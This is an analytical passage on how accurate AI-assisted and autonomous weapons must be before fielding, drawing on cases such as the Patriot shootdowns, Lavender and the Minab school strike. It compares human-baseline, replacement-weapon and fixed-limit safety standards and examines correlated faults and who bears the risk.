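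These percentages measure hits. In the systems Bondar describes, the operator finds and confirms the target, and the software then steers the drone to it. The figures do not show how often software would choose a wrong target by itself, how often operators confirmed a wrong one, or where the failed drones came down. "Hit" is also a loose term here, because Ukrainian forces expect to strike within a reasonable distance of the target, not at an exact point on it.

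The figures come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers rather than controlled trials, and they are not fully consistent. The CSIS study describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is right if unguided drones succeed 20% of the time but too low if they succeed 10% of the time. It also gives a success rate of 30% to 50% for highly skilled operators, for whom the gain would be closer to twofold.

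Better guidance probably reduces one kind of accidental harm, because fewer armed drones crash in places that nobody chose. At a success rate of 15%, nearly six drones fail for every one that succeeds, while at 75%, only one fails for every three that succeed.

Some Ukrainian drones also carry software that finds possible targets. One product, ZIR, can label infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries and tanks, and its manufacturer told Bondar that it locks on from a kilometre away. She does not report how often it confuses a civilian minivan with a military vehicle. Developers have to retrain such software frequently because both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage. Fog, snow and built-up areas also still cause problems.

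Manufacturers also told Bondar that their systems could hit vehicles moving at 64 or even 80 kilometres an hour. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The two accounts may describe different drones or dates, but the disagreement is a reason to treat manufacturers' figures as claims about performance in good conditions.

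In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that both sides mostly used AI for particular tasks such as final guidance. So by early 2025 the war had produced a lot of evidence about guidance but very little about weapons that select their own targets.

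### The USS Vincennes

Official inquiries into older automated weapons show in more detail how errors happen. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with missile control and can fire automatically, but in this case the crew decided to fire.

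The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Several sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the Aegis recordings later showed that it had been climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the system had worked as designed, and that stress had probably led the crew to misread the data to fit the attack they expected.

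The captain had about four minutes, enough time for someone to compare two altitude readings and see that the aircraft was climbing. But the large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from a small display and work out the trend themselves. The crew radioed warnings, but only on military and emergency frequencies, and the pilots did not respond.

Fogarty recommended displaying altitude on the large screens. The Navy later funded a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress, and fitted ships in the area with radios that could monitor civilian air traffic control.

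Aegis had the correct data and the humans got it wrong, as supporters of automation can reasonably point out. But Aegis had not established what the aircraft was. If the crew had left the system to fire automatically on anything approaching from Bandar Abbas, it would have fired on the airliner despite tracking it accurately.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Fifteen years later, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers made the opposite mistake and believed a computer that was wrong. Their Patriot batteries, which fire ground-based missiles that can intercept aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

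The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading for the battery. The aircraft's identification equipment should have answered an automatic radio query with a friendly code, but it did not respond. A human had to approve each launch, and the crew approved this one.

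The Register (2004) reported that the British inquiry blamed a failure of the Tornado's identification system, and that the American troops were inexperienced, depended heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the crew had about a minute to decide. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.

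The crew could have waited or questioned the label, but little in their training encouraged them to. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that for 12 years it had trained Patriot officers to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and that their skill at tracking friendly and enemy aircraft had declined as a result.

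After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the batteries on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April a Patriot's radar picked up what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Scharre explains that the track was false, probably because of interference from other radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an attack. Because the battery was still in automatic firing mode, the switch caused it to launch at once. A missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Investigators never established why the missile had turned towards his aircraft.

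Of the two cases, this one was closer to an autonomous weapon. A person could have prevented the launch by leaving the battery on standby or changing the mode first, but the operator either did not know which mode it was in or forgot under pressure. The previous week's safety measure worked only if nobody made that mistake.

#### Automation bias

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory examined the human role in both shootdowns after an Army commander asked for a separate assessment. Its researchers called what they found automation bias, which they defined as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The operators had formal control of the weapon but had in effect handed the decision to the computer. Army investigators also criticised a wider culture of trusting the system without question.

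Scharre treats the Tornado shootdown as the failure of three independent safeguards: the computer's classification, the identification equipment and the operator. But the operator's judgement depended partly on the other two. The computer had already labelled the aircraft a missile, the missing identification signal appeared to confirm the label, and the crew had learned to trust both.

Automation bias can come from time pressure as well as carelessness. Ballistic missiles arrive so fast that a crew under heavy attack has no time to question every label, and an operator who hesitates could lose the base. The Patriots engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their areas and probably destroyed every one. But accepting labels without question was dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying. Operators can also trust automation too little. Scharre gives the example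 of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots intervened wrongly and crashed the airliner in 2009.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in which it was used. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. Because of this base-rate problem, even a very small chance of misidentifying each friendly aircraft was enough to cause a shootdown.

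The accidents' ratings under MIL-STD-882E would also vary greatly with the unit used to measure exposure. The table uses the standard's example probabilities and treats each shootdown as a Catastrophic mishap. The board estimated only that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so the last row assumes more than two million.

| Unit | Friendly aircraft shot down | Probability level | Risk |
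|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagement | 2 in 11 | Frequent | High |
| Coalition sortie | 1 in 20,500 | Remote | Serious |
| Observation of a friendly aircraft | under 1 in 1,000,000 | Improbable | Medium |

Army investigators called the 18% rate in the first row unacceptable, yet a programme manager could accept the risk in the last row. The rate per engagement is more useful for judging whether a decision to fire was sound. Pilots deciding whether to fly past a battery would care more about the rate per sortie.

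The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, which had clearly performed poorly in many exercises, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also recommended that batteries share more information with other air defences and that operators have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. In 2004 the U.S. Army reported that it had already modified the Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. Giving operators more control helps only if they have other information and enough time to use it, so requiring a second confirmation before firing would not have saved the Tornado.

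### The South African anti-aircraft gun

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. The gun, which can aim and fire under computer control, had jammed. It then swung round and fired towards soldiers at nearby guns.

Early news reports speculated that a software fault caused the accident, and people still cite it as a case of a robot weapon firing on its users. South Africa's defence ministry later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, which press accounts traced to a broken pin in the gun. There is no public evidence that the gun's software selected the soldiers as targets.

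Once the gun began to swing, the soldiers beside it had almost no chance to stop it. A solid barrier to the barrels' movement would have protected them whatever the cause of the fault. Much less is publicly known about what the army changed afterwards than about the changes in the Patriot case. Of these accidents, this one is the closest to what conventional weapon safety limits already cover, because a part broke and the weapon fired when and where nobody wanted it to, much as a shell with a faulty fuze might explode.

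### Errors in targeting software

Software can also contribute to a wrong strike long before anyone launches a weapon. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program had marked as many as 37,000 people. By their account, staff checked several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then received permission to use the lists widely. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

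If the officers' figure is right, about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not militants. Because this is a share of the people marked, it already takes the base rate into account. If the rate held for the whole list, 3,700 names would be wrong. The figure does not include relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people the software had marked correctly.

People approved the names that Lavender marked, and separate forces carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. The approval may have been a weak safeguard. Officers told Abraham that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

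#### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The attack killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Earlier counts were as high as 175. Citing two American officials, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) had already described a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible.

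The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian naval base. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that the school was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019 but, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

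American forces used the Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. It combined intelligence for staff and suggested which unit could best strike each target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site.

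Bloomberg's sources inside the investigation named several causes, including overreliance on AI, faulty intelligence and old images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff had expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. It has since added tools that look for such inconsistencies.

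None of this establishes that AI chose the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether any AI model or other software was to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also from March, quoted sources who blamed people working from outdated information. That is compatible with Bloomberg's later account. If staff stopped checking because they assumed the software would do it, their error was to misjudge what the software could do.

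The Tomahawks were not autonomous weapons either, since people had assigned their target before launch. Better recognition of tanks or missiles would not have corrected an old database entry, but a comparison with recent satellite images or a phone call to someone who knew the area might have. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that AI helped the military process targets faster and that some staff relied on it for a check it did not perform.

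By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its full investigation, and officials planned to hold it back until at least after the November elections. Meanwhile, the military revised its targeting doctrine. According to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, the new text warns against overreliance on AI without human oversight, but also anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. That person would be in much the same position as the Patriot operators.

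### Are accidents inevitable?

Scharre argues that militaries can make accidents with complex automated weapons rarer but cannot eliminate them. He draws on *Normal Accidents*, a book by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who identified two features that make a system prone to disaster. The first is complexity, which allows small faults to combine in unforeseen ways. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

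Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve closed in the emergency cooling system, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened and failed to close. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the pressure valve was stuck open. Each fault was ordinary, and each safety device had seemed sensible when engineers installed it.

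The second Patriot shootdown followed a similar pattern. Radar interference, a new standby rule and a forgotten firing mode, which might each have been harmless alone, combined to cause a missile launch before anyone understood what was happening. Scharre expects such failures to be more dangerous in autonomous weapons than in weapons that need approval for each shot, since a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

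In one sense, his conclusion that accidents will happen is true of almost any machine. Even fuzes that meet the one-in-a-million limit will sometimes fail if an army makes enough of them. His conclusion therefore does not show that accidents will happen more often than a threshold allows.

Scharre also claims that designers of complex systems often cannot predict the accident rate, because they do not know all the ways in which parts, operators and surroundings may interact. This is a bigger problem for a threshold than the inevitability of accidents. An official can accept a known risk of one in 10,000, but it is hard to know what risk the official is accepting if the estimate leaves out the most likely cause of an accident.

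Other researchers are more optimistic, and point to organisations that have run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. The US Navy started a strict submarine safety programme after losing the USS Thresher in 1963, and has not lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre himself acknowledges that nuclear power and space travel became safer after their early disasters. But submarine crews can practise diving every day in the same sea where they would fight, whereas an air-defence crew cannot practise against a real enemy's missiles amid 41,000 wartime flights. The Patriot crews had prepared for a different kind of battle.

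Good records of near misses, which civil aviation relies on heavily, would help establish how often such accidents occur. Military records are harder to obtain. The Pentagon classified the Defense Science Board's full Patriot report and released only a summary. Even investigators with access to the classified material often had too little data to determine exactly what failed. In Ukraine, companies can train their software on the defence ministry's images only inside a protected system, so outsiders cannot check how many of those images show civilian vehicles.

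Secrecy also affects which errors become public. The Patriot crews killed allied airmen whose governments wanted an explanation, and journalists could compare satellite images of the Minab school from different years. A mistaken strike behind enemy lines may never become known. But armies seldom publish the number of uneventful engagements, so a few well-known accidents can make a weapon look worse than it is. Readers can at least calculate an error rate for the Patriot in 2003 by dividing two mistaken shootdowns by 11 engagements. No armed force appears to have published the number of errors or engagements for a weapon that selects its targets with a learned recogniser.

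## Should an autonomous weapon be compared with a human or with a fixed limit?

Suppose an army measured its loitering munition's error rate and found that it struck a wrong target once in 500 engagements. That might be a tenth of the error rate of the army's own crews, but it would be 2,000 times a limit of one in a million. Whether the munition did better than the shell it replaced would depend on what the army counts. People could therefore agree on the error rate and still disagree about whether the munition is safe enough.

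### No worse than a human

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for judging autonomous weapons against people. Soldiers get frightened, tired and angry. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, which Arkin cites, about one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot would not act out of revenge, and it could hold its fire until a target was confirmed, because an army can replace a robot. Arkin argues that if robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, using them would save civilian lives. He has preferred a moratorium to a ban, so that researchers can find out whether robots can meet that standard.

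American officials made a similar argument in a 2018 working paper for the United Nations talks. They suggested that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making strikes more accurate, deactivating munitions that had missed, and sparing troops the need to return fire at once. NSCAI, a commission on AI that Congress set up, also thought autonomous weapons could reduce accidental engagements if armed forces designed, tested and used them properly.

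According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, more than 70 states at the March 2026 session supported a different approach, a binding standard of human control or judgement. This standard would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than people do.

The best argument for the human standard is that it considers what would happen without the munition. If crews strike a wrong target once in 50 engagements, they will make about 20 wrong strikes in 1,000, while the munition would make two. A fixed limit that kept the munition out of service would then cause about 18 extra wrong strikes.

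An army could also test whether the munition's error rate is below one in 50. Testers would need 149 trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that it is, compared with three million for a limit of one in a million.

#### What is known about human error

The army would also need to know how often its crews strike wrong targets, which most published figures do not measure. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action. That share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans, and it does not show how often American crews misidentified what they fired at.

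Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, cited an analysis of civilian casualties that American forces had caused in Afghanistan. Misidentification accounted for about half of the casualties examined, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. This suggests that better identification could save many lives. But because the figure is a share of casualties, it doesn't give the error rate, which could be one in 20 engagements or one in 2,000.

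Estimates that do count strikes have differed by a factor of 31. In 2017 the American-led coalition in Iraq acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in every 157 air strikes. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited strike sites in northern Iraq for The New York Times Magazine and found civilian deaths in one in five. A munition that killed civilians in one strike out of 50 would look much worse than human crews by the coalition's figure and much better by the journalists'. Both figures also include strikes that hit the intended target and killed people nearby.

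An army could instead put crews and munitions through the same trials. In 150 trials, a crew with a true error rate of one in 50 would make about three mistakes, from which the testers could conclude only that the rate was probably between 0.4% and 6%. They would need many more trials to get a useful baseline, and even that might not hold in combat, where crews fear for their lives. Combat records would be misleading if commanders sent munitions over open desert and left the towns to human crews, because the munitions could have the better record even if they were worse at identifying vehicles.

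The crews' performance also depends on software. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, calls the distinction between AI that advises on targets and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. That goes too far, since an attentive operator can still refuse a strike. But the Patriot crews in 2003 showed how easily people come to approve a computer's recommendations. Comparing an autonomous weapon with such crews would partly mean comparing it with the software that advises them.

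Finally, an error rate per engagement leaves out the number of engagements. If the munition is so cheap that the army attacks 20,000 vehicles instead of 1,000, it will strike about 40 wrong targets, twice as many as the crews did.

### Certifying weapons by performance

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed certifying autonomous weapons against the human standard. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for Technology and Society, she argued that "meaningful human control" is often an illusion, because operators have to decide under time pressure with poor information. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

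Cummings proposed that senior officials certify that a target was legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Engineers would certify, through rigorous testing, that the weapon could identify and engage such targets better than people in similar circumstances. For moving or unexpected targets, she wanted the weapon to be significantly better. If a weapon ever met that test, she thought armed forces would have a duty to use it. She also wanted to end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

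According to Cummings, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the test for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets because it is more accurate than a pilot, who may be tired, overloaded or under fire. But people choose a Tomahawk's target before launch, so the comparison covers only how accurately it reaches that target. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs because the target coordinates were wrong, and the Minab school strike seems to have begun with a similar mistake. More accurate delivery would not have prevented either strike. Cummings acknowledged this limitation, and she did not expect image recognition to meet the test for moving targets in the near future.

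Her recent work puts more weight on what AI cannot yet be trusted to do. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she called for a moratorium on using generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to control or guide weapons. The moratorium would last until researchers could predict when such models will produce false information and developers had realistic test ranges. Much of her evidence concerned GPT-4, which later models have far surpassed, so the error rates she quoted are out of date. Her demand for a way to predict errors still stands, because even rare errors can occur when the consequences are most serious.

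The moratorium did not cover all AI. Cummings still thought AI might work for an easy strike, such as one on a building on a sunny day. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she favours strict governance and testing over outright bans on AI-enabled weapons, but still considers generative AI highly unsuitable for them. So she has kept the idea of certification, but now stresses that the testing science needed for it does not exist yet.

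Cummings's main evidence for this comes from self-driving cars. Developers had expected the cars to miss objects, but they did not know how often the cars would brake hard for objects that were not there and get hit from behind until crash data came in from public roads. She reports about twice as many of these crashes as crashes from missed objects. A certifier who had tested only for typical human mistakes would not have looked for this failure.

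Others have since proposed certification. Deveraux (2026) makes it one pillar of a framework for using lethal autonomous weapons. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require certification before the Pentagon buys AI systems. It also recommends that operators get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is better than none but may be too short, since the Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down a British Tornado had about a minute.

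### No worse than the weapon it replaces

Engineers sometimes compare a new machine with the one it replaces instead of with a human operator. French railway engineers have a formal rule for this, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Armies usually know more about their old weapons than about their crews' judgement, because they have fired many of those weapons and kept records. Under this standard, a buyer also cannot reject a weapon for being imperfect if it is safer than the old one.

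The difficulty is deciding which harm to count. Suppose an army can destroy a tank with either 100 unguided shells or two munitions that search for tanks by themselves. For both weapons, one round in 200 injures someone in a building near the intended target, and one in 50 fails to explode. In addition, one in 100 of the seeking munitions attacks a civilian vehicle. These rates are invented. The table gives the average number of events per tank destroyed.

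| Harm counted | 100 unguided shells | 2 seeking munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that injure someone near the intended target | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Unexploded rounds left behind | 2 | 0.04 |
| Attacks on a civilian vehicle mistaken for a tank | 0 | 0.02 |

The seeking munitions cause 0.03 harmful strikes per tank destroyed, compared with 0.5 for the shells, but each round fired is three times as likely to cause one (1.5% compared with 0.5%). If the army counts people injured instead of strikes, the result depends on how many people are in the civilian vehicles. If each strike near a target injures one person and each strike on a civilian vehicle injures ten, the munitions injure 0.21 people per tank destroyed and the shells injure 0.5. If each vehicle is a bus with 30 passengers, the munitions injure 0.61 people per tank, which makes them the worse choice.

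The shells do much more damage to the neighbourhood than the munition does, but a reviewer who looked only for attacks on the wrong vehicle would prefer them because they cannot pursue one. It would be odd to reject the munition on that ground alone. However, the two weapons put different people at risk. The shells endanger those who live near the tank, while the munition can kill somebody on the far side of its search area who had no reason to think there was a target nearby.

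The army must also be honest about what it would have done without the new weapon. A lawful commander would probably not have fired 100 unguided shells at a tank parked beside a hospital. In that case, the new weapon isn't replacing another attack, so any harm it does is additional.

### A fixed limit

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk for military AI. They point out that earlier risk analysts did not use it because no human could do the job of a nuclear reactor. Some people now want to make average human performance the threshold, arguing that AI replaces human labour. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so it should be assessed like other safety-critical machinery, whatever job it takes over.

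A fixed limit is also harder to manipulate. An army that wants its munition to pass the human standard can compare it with poorly trained or exhausted crews. A limit of one wrong target in 10,000 engagements would stay the same however badly people performed, so a military that got worse at identifying targets could not use that decline to justify buying less reliable weapons.

Their point about unfamiliar failures shows that a comparison needs more than a single average. Human performance still matters, because if people will carry out the strikes whenever the machine does not, their error rate affects how many civilians die.

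Someone also has to choose the fixed limit. No existing numerical limit for weapons covers strikes on the wrong target, so a reviewer could not reuse one. The limits that Khlaaf and Myers West admire are themselves based on comparisons. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose work they draw on, based the limit for nuclear power on the risks people accept in everyday life. A fixed limit for weapons would need a similar reference point, and it is not obvious what counts as an everyday risk for someone living near a front line.

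Starr's work helps in deciding what to limit. Engineers now distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person will die, from societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. A weapon can pose a low risk of one kind and a high risk of the other, and comparing average error rates may not reveal either risk.

### A thousand munitions

Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions in one night, and each has an independent 1% chance of striking a wrong target. A second army also launches 1,000, but its munitions share a software fault. On one night in 100, some condition, such as an unusual kind of haze, triggers the fault and every munition strikes a wrong target, and on other nights none does.

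| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong strikes per night | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong strikes | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of more than 20 | about 1 in 670 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of 1,000 | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

If human crews make mistakes in 2% of attacks, or about 20 in 1,000, both fleets pass the human standard. Both would fail a fixed limit of one wrong target in 200 engagements. The severity categories in the MIL-STD-882E risk matrix do not distinguish them either, because one possible death is enough for the top category. A reviewer needs a limit on societal risk to separate the fleets, for example that no single fault may have more than a one-in-100,000 chance per night of causing over 50 wrong strikes.

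The second fleet also has a 60% chance of getting through 50 nights without a mistake, so it can look excellent for a long time. The army would then have only 50 independent trials, one for each night. An analyst who instead treated the resulting 50,000 strikes as independent trials would be 95% confident that the error rate was below about one in 17,000, when it was actually one in 100.

Scharre uses this kind of failure to argue that autonomous weapons carry a different risk from weapons that need approval for each attack, even if they make fewer mistakes. He measures a weapon's "damage potential" by how much harm it could do before a person could correct it. This depends on its warhead, speed, range and ammunition supply, and on how long an operator takes to notice the fault and act. Because identical weapons are likely to share a flaw, he adds up the damage potential of all those in use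 at once.

If three radar-hunting weapons shared a seeker that began targeting friendly radars, its error rate would be the same in each, but the number of wrong strikes could differ. The crew of an aircraft with HARM missiles can stop firing after the first mistake. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but its operators may be unable to recall others already in the air. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it had none left.

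Armies can reduce this risk without improving the software. If the second army launched 50 munitions at a time and checked the results before sending more, the shared fault would cause 50 wrong strikes instead of 1,000. Its average would fall from ten wrong strikes a night to 0.5. The first army would gain little from this, since its errors do not come in groups. But it may be impossible to find out what each munition hit behind enemy lines, and an army trying to overwhelm an enemy's defences will want to launch everything at once.

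Scharre argues that differences between people naturally protect them against mass failure, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is true when soldiers look at separate targets and judge for themselves, but less so when they rely on the same database, rules or recommendation program, since any number of officers could approve strikes from the same outdated list. Human approval limits a shared fault only if the people approving have some independent way to notice it.

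### The danger of not having the weapon

Unlike most manufacturers, armed forces have a reason to tolerate accidents, because an enemy may kill people whom the weapon would have protected. Braun and colleagues therefore weigh three risks: the weapon's unintended harm, its intended harm, and the harm from an attack that nobody stops. Engineers should reduce unintended harm as they would in a civilian machine, but reducing the intended harm would defeat the weapon's purpose.

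For an air-defence system, Braun and colleagues compare deploying it with leaving it undeployed. Without deployment, attacks go unopposed, though missiles in a depot can still cause accidents. With deployment, fewer attacks succeed, but the system may draw fire or lead the enemy to escalate. If deployment reduces the external threat enough, they think the balance may justify or even require the system.

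For example, suppose attacks on a town would kill 100 people a year. An air-defence battery would prevent 80 of those deaths, but accidents with its missiles would kill five people. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 25, so the town would be much safer with the battery, even though nobody would accept that accident rate from a factory.

This does not make all five accidental deaths acceptable. If a modest redesign would cut them to one without weakening the defence, the right comparison is between 25 deaths and 21, and the attacks do not justify omitting the redesign. The danger of having no weapon can justify fielding an imperfect one, but it justifies a particular accident rate only when a safer version would arrive too late, cost too much or protect fewer people. Pentagon leaders have used a broader form of the argument to press for adopting AI quickly. Whether it justifies skipping a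 particular safety test depends on how much protection would be lost during the delay.

The answer also depends on a forecast of how many people attacks would kill. Some accidents, such as a missile igniting on its launcher, can happen whether or not anyone attacks. If all five deaths came from such accidents, the battery would kill more people than it saved if attacks would otherwise have killed fewer than about six people a year. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that external threats are extremely hard to calculate. Weapons can take decades to develop, so the threat may have changed completely by the time they enter service. The officials who estimate the threat may want the weapon, and secrecy can keep others from checking their figures.

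The argument is strongest for air defence, because the missile often protects the same people its debris could fall on. It is weaker for a munition that finds and attacks tanks in enemy territory, because that munition protects one side's soldiers and towns while its mistakes kill civilians on the other side, who may gain nothing from it.

### Who bears the risk

Koopman and Widen object to judging safety by totals for a similar reason. They imagine self-driving cars that cut a country's road deaths from 40,000 a year to 20,000 but double the number of pedestrians killed, from 7,000 to 14,000. Many people would refuse to call that safe. The worry has some basis in practice. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, and 11 of them were in or around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

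A target recogniser could do the same. Suppose 2,000 civilian vehicles, 20 of them ambulances, use the roads in a war zone. Human crews mistakenly strike 20 vehicles at random, so each vehicle has a 1% chance of being hit. An autonomous munition mistakenly strikes only ten, but all ten are ambulances, because something about their shape confuses its target recogniser. The number of mistakes halves, but an ambulance crew's risk of being hit rises from 1% to 50%.

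In reply, Braun and colleagues argue that their balance for defensive weapons does not unfairly shift risk between groups, because they weigh the benefit against the collateral damage within the same situation instead of adding up results from many. This answers part of the objection, but people in the same situation can still face very different risks. A battery on the edge of a city may protect ministries in the centre while its debris falls on the suburbs.

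A commander could reply that war always distributes danger unevenly, and that refusing the munition would mean ten more people's vehicles being hit to spare the ambulances. That is a serious argument if those are the only choices. But the laws of war require commanders to judge proportionality attack by attack, so lives saved in one strike cannot justify excessive harm in another. The laws also give ambulances special protection.

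Koopman and Widen would treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must all meet, and lower total risk can be one of them. An army could require that the munition make fewer wrong strikes than its crews do, that the damage from any shared fault be capped, and that the risk to ambulances not increase. It might meet the last requirement without a better recogniser by keeping the munition away from the roads to hospitals, though enemy tanks could then use those roads too.

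## Have AI developers and the Pentagon weakened established safety practice?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over deciding what limits an autonomous weapon must meet and what counts as evidence that it meets them. They say that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept from a dangerous technology, as they did for nuclear power, but nobody has done this for AI. AI developers have given looser meanings to terms such as "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming", and they test their models on general tasks instead of particular military ones. Governments anxious to stay ahead of China accept the results, so armed forces field systems that older rules would have kept out.

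The argument is mainly about foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. These include the large AI models behind chatbots. The recogniser on a loitering munition is usually a much smaller network trained for one job. The point about who sets the limits applies to both, but the complaint about general tests applies mostly to foundation models.

### Starr's limits for nuclear power

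The risk analyst Chauncey Starr helped develop one of the first atomic bombs and later worked on nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that he did not treat the race as a reason to relax safety. He believed that engineers in a democracy should estimate a technology's risk and let society decide how much risk to accept. He considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts made that decision themselves.

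Starr's upper limit for nuclear power, a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 per person, would mean 100 deaths a year in a city of a million people. He also proposed a much stricter design target of one in 100 million, or one death a century in the same city. (The quotation in Khlaaf and Myers West's paper gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people a year, but one in 100 million is 0.01.)

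Limits like these apply to each person's yearly risk of being killed rather than to the risk per engagement. Suppose a million civilians live where an army uses its loitering munitions, and each strike on a wrong target kills five of them. Starr's upper limit would allow 20 such strikes a year. If the munition picks a wrong target once in 500 engagements, the army could use it 10,000 times a year. The design target would allow one wrong strike every 500 years, so the army could use the munition only about once a year.

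The nuclear precedent is less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. In a 1969 article, Starr inferred what risks the public would accept from accident statistics rather than by asking people, on the theory that people accept the risks they live with. He concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly and found that they considered many existing risks too high. The American nuclear regulator did consult the public before adopting its safety goals, but that was not until 1986, nearly 30 years after the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened.

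MIL-STD-882E is also an awkward model for a public threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to preserve established military standards, but under this one, acceptable risk is whatever the responsible official will accept. The standard does keep that decision away from the company that sells the weapon. The official works for an elected government and must record the decision, and Congress can ask about it later. This part of their argument is strong because Starr's separation between those who estimate a risk and those who accept it does not depend on how anyone chose the threshold.

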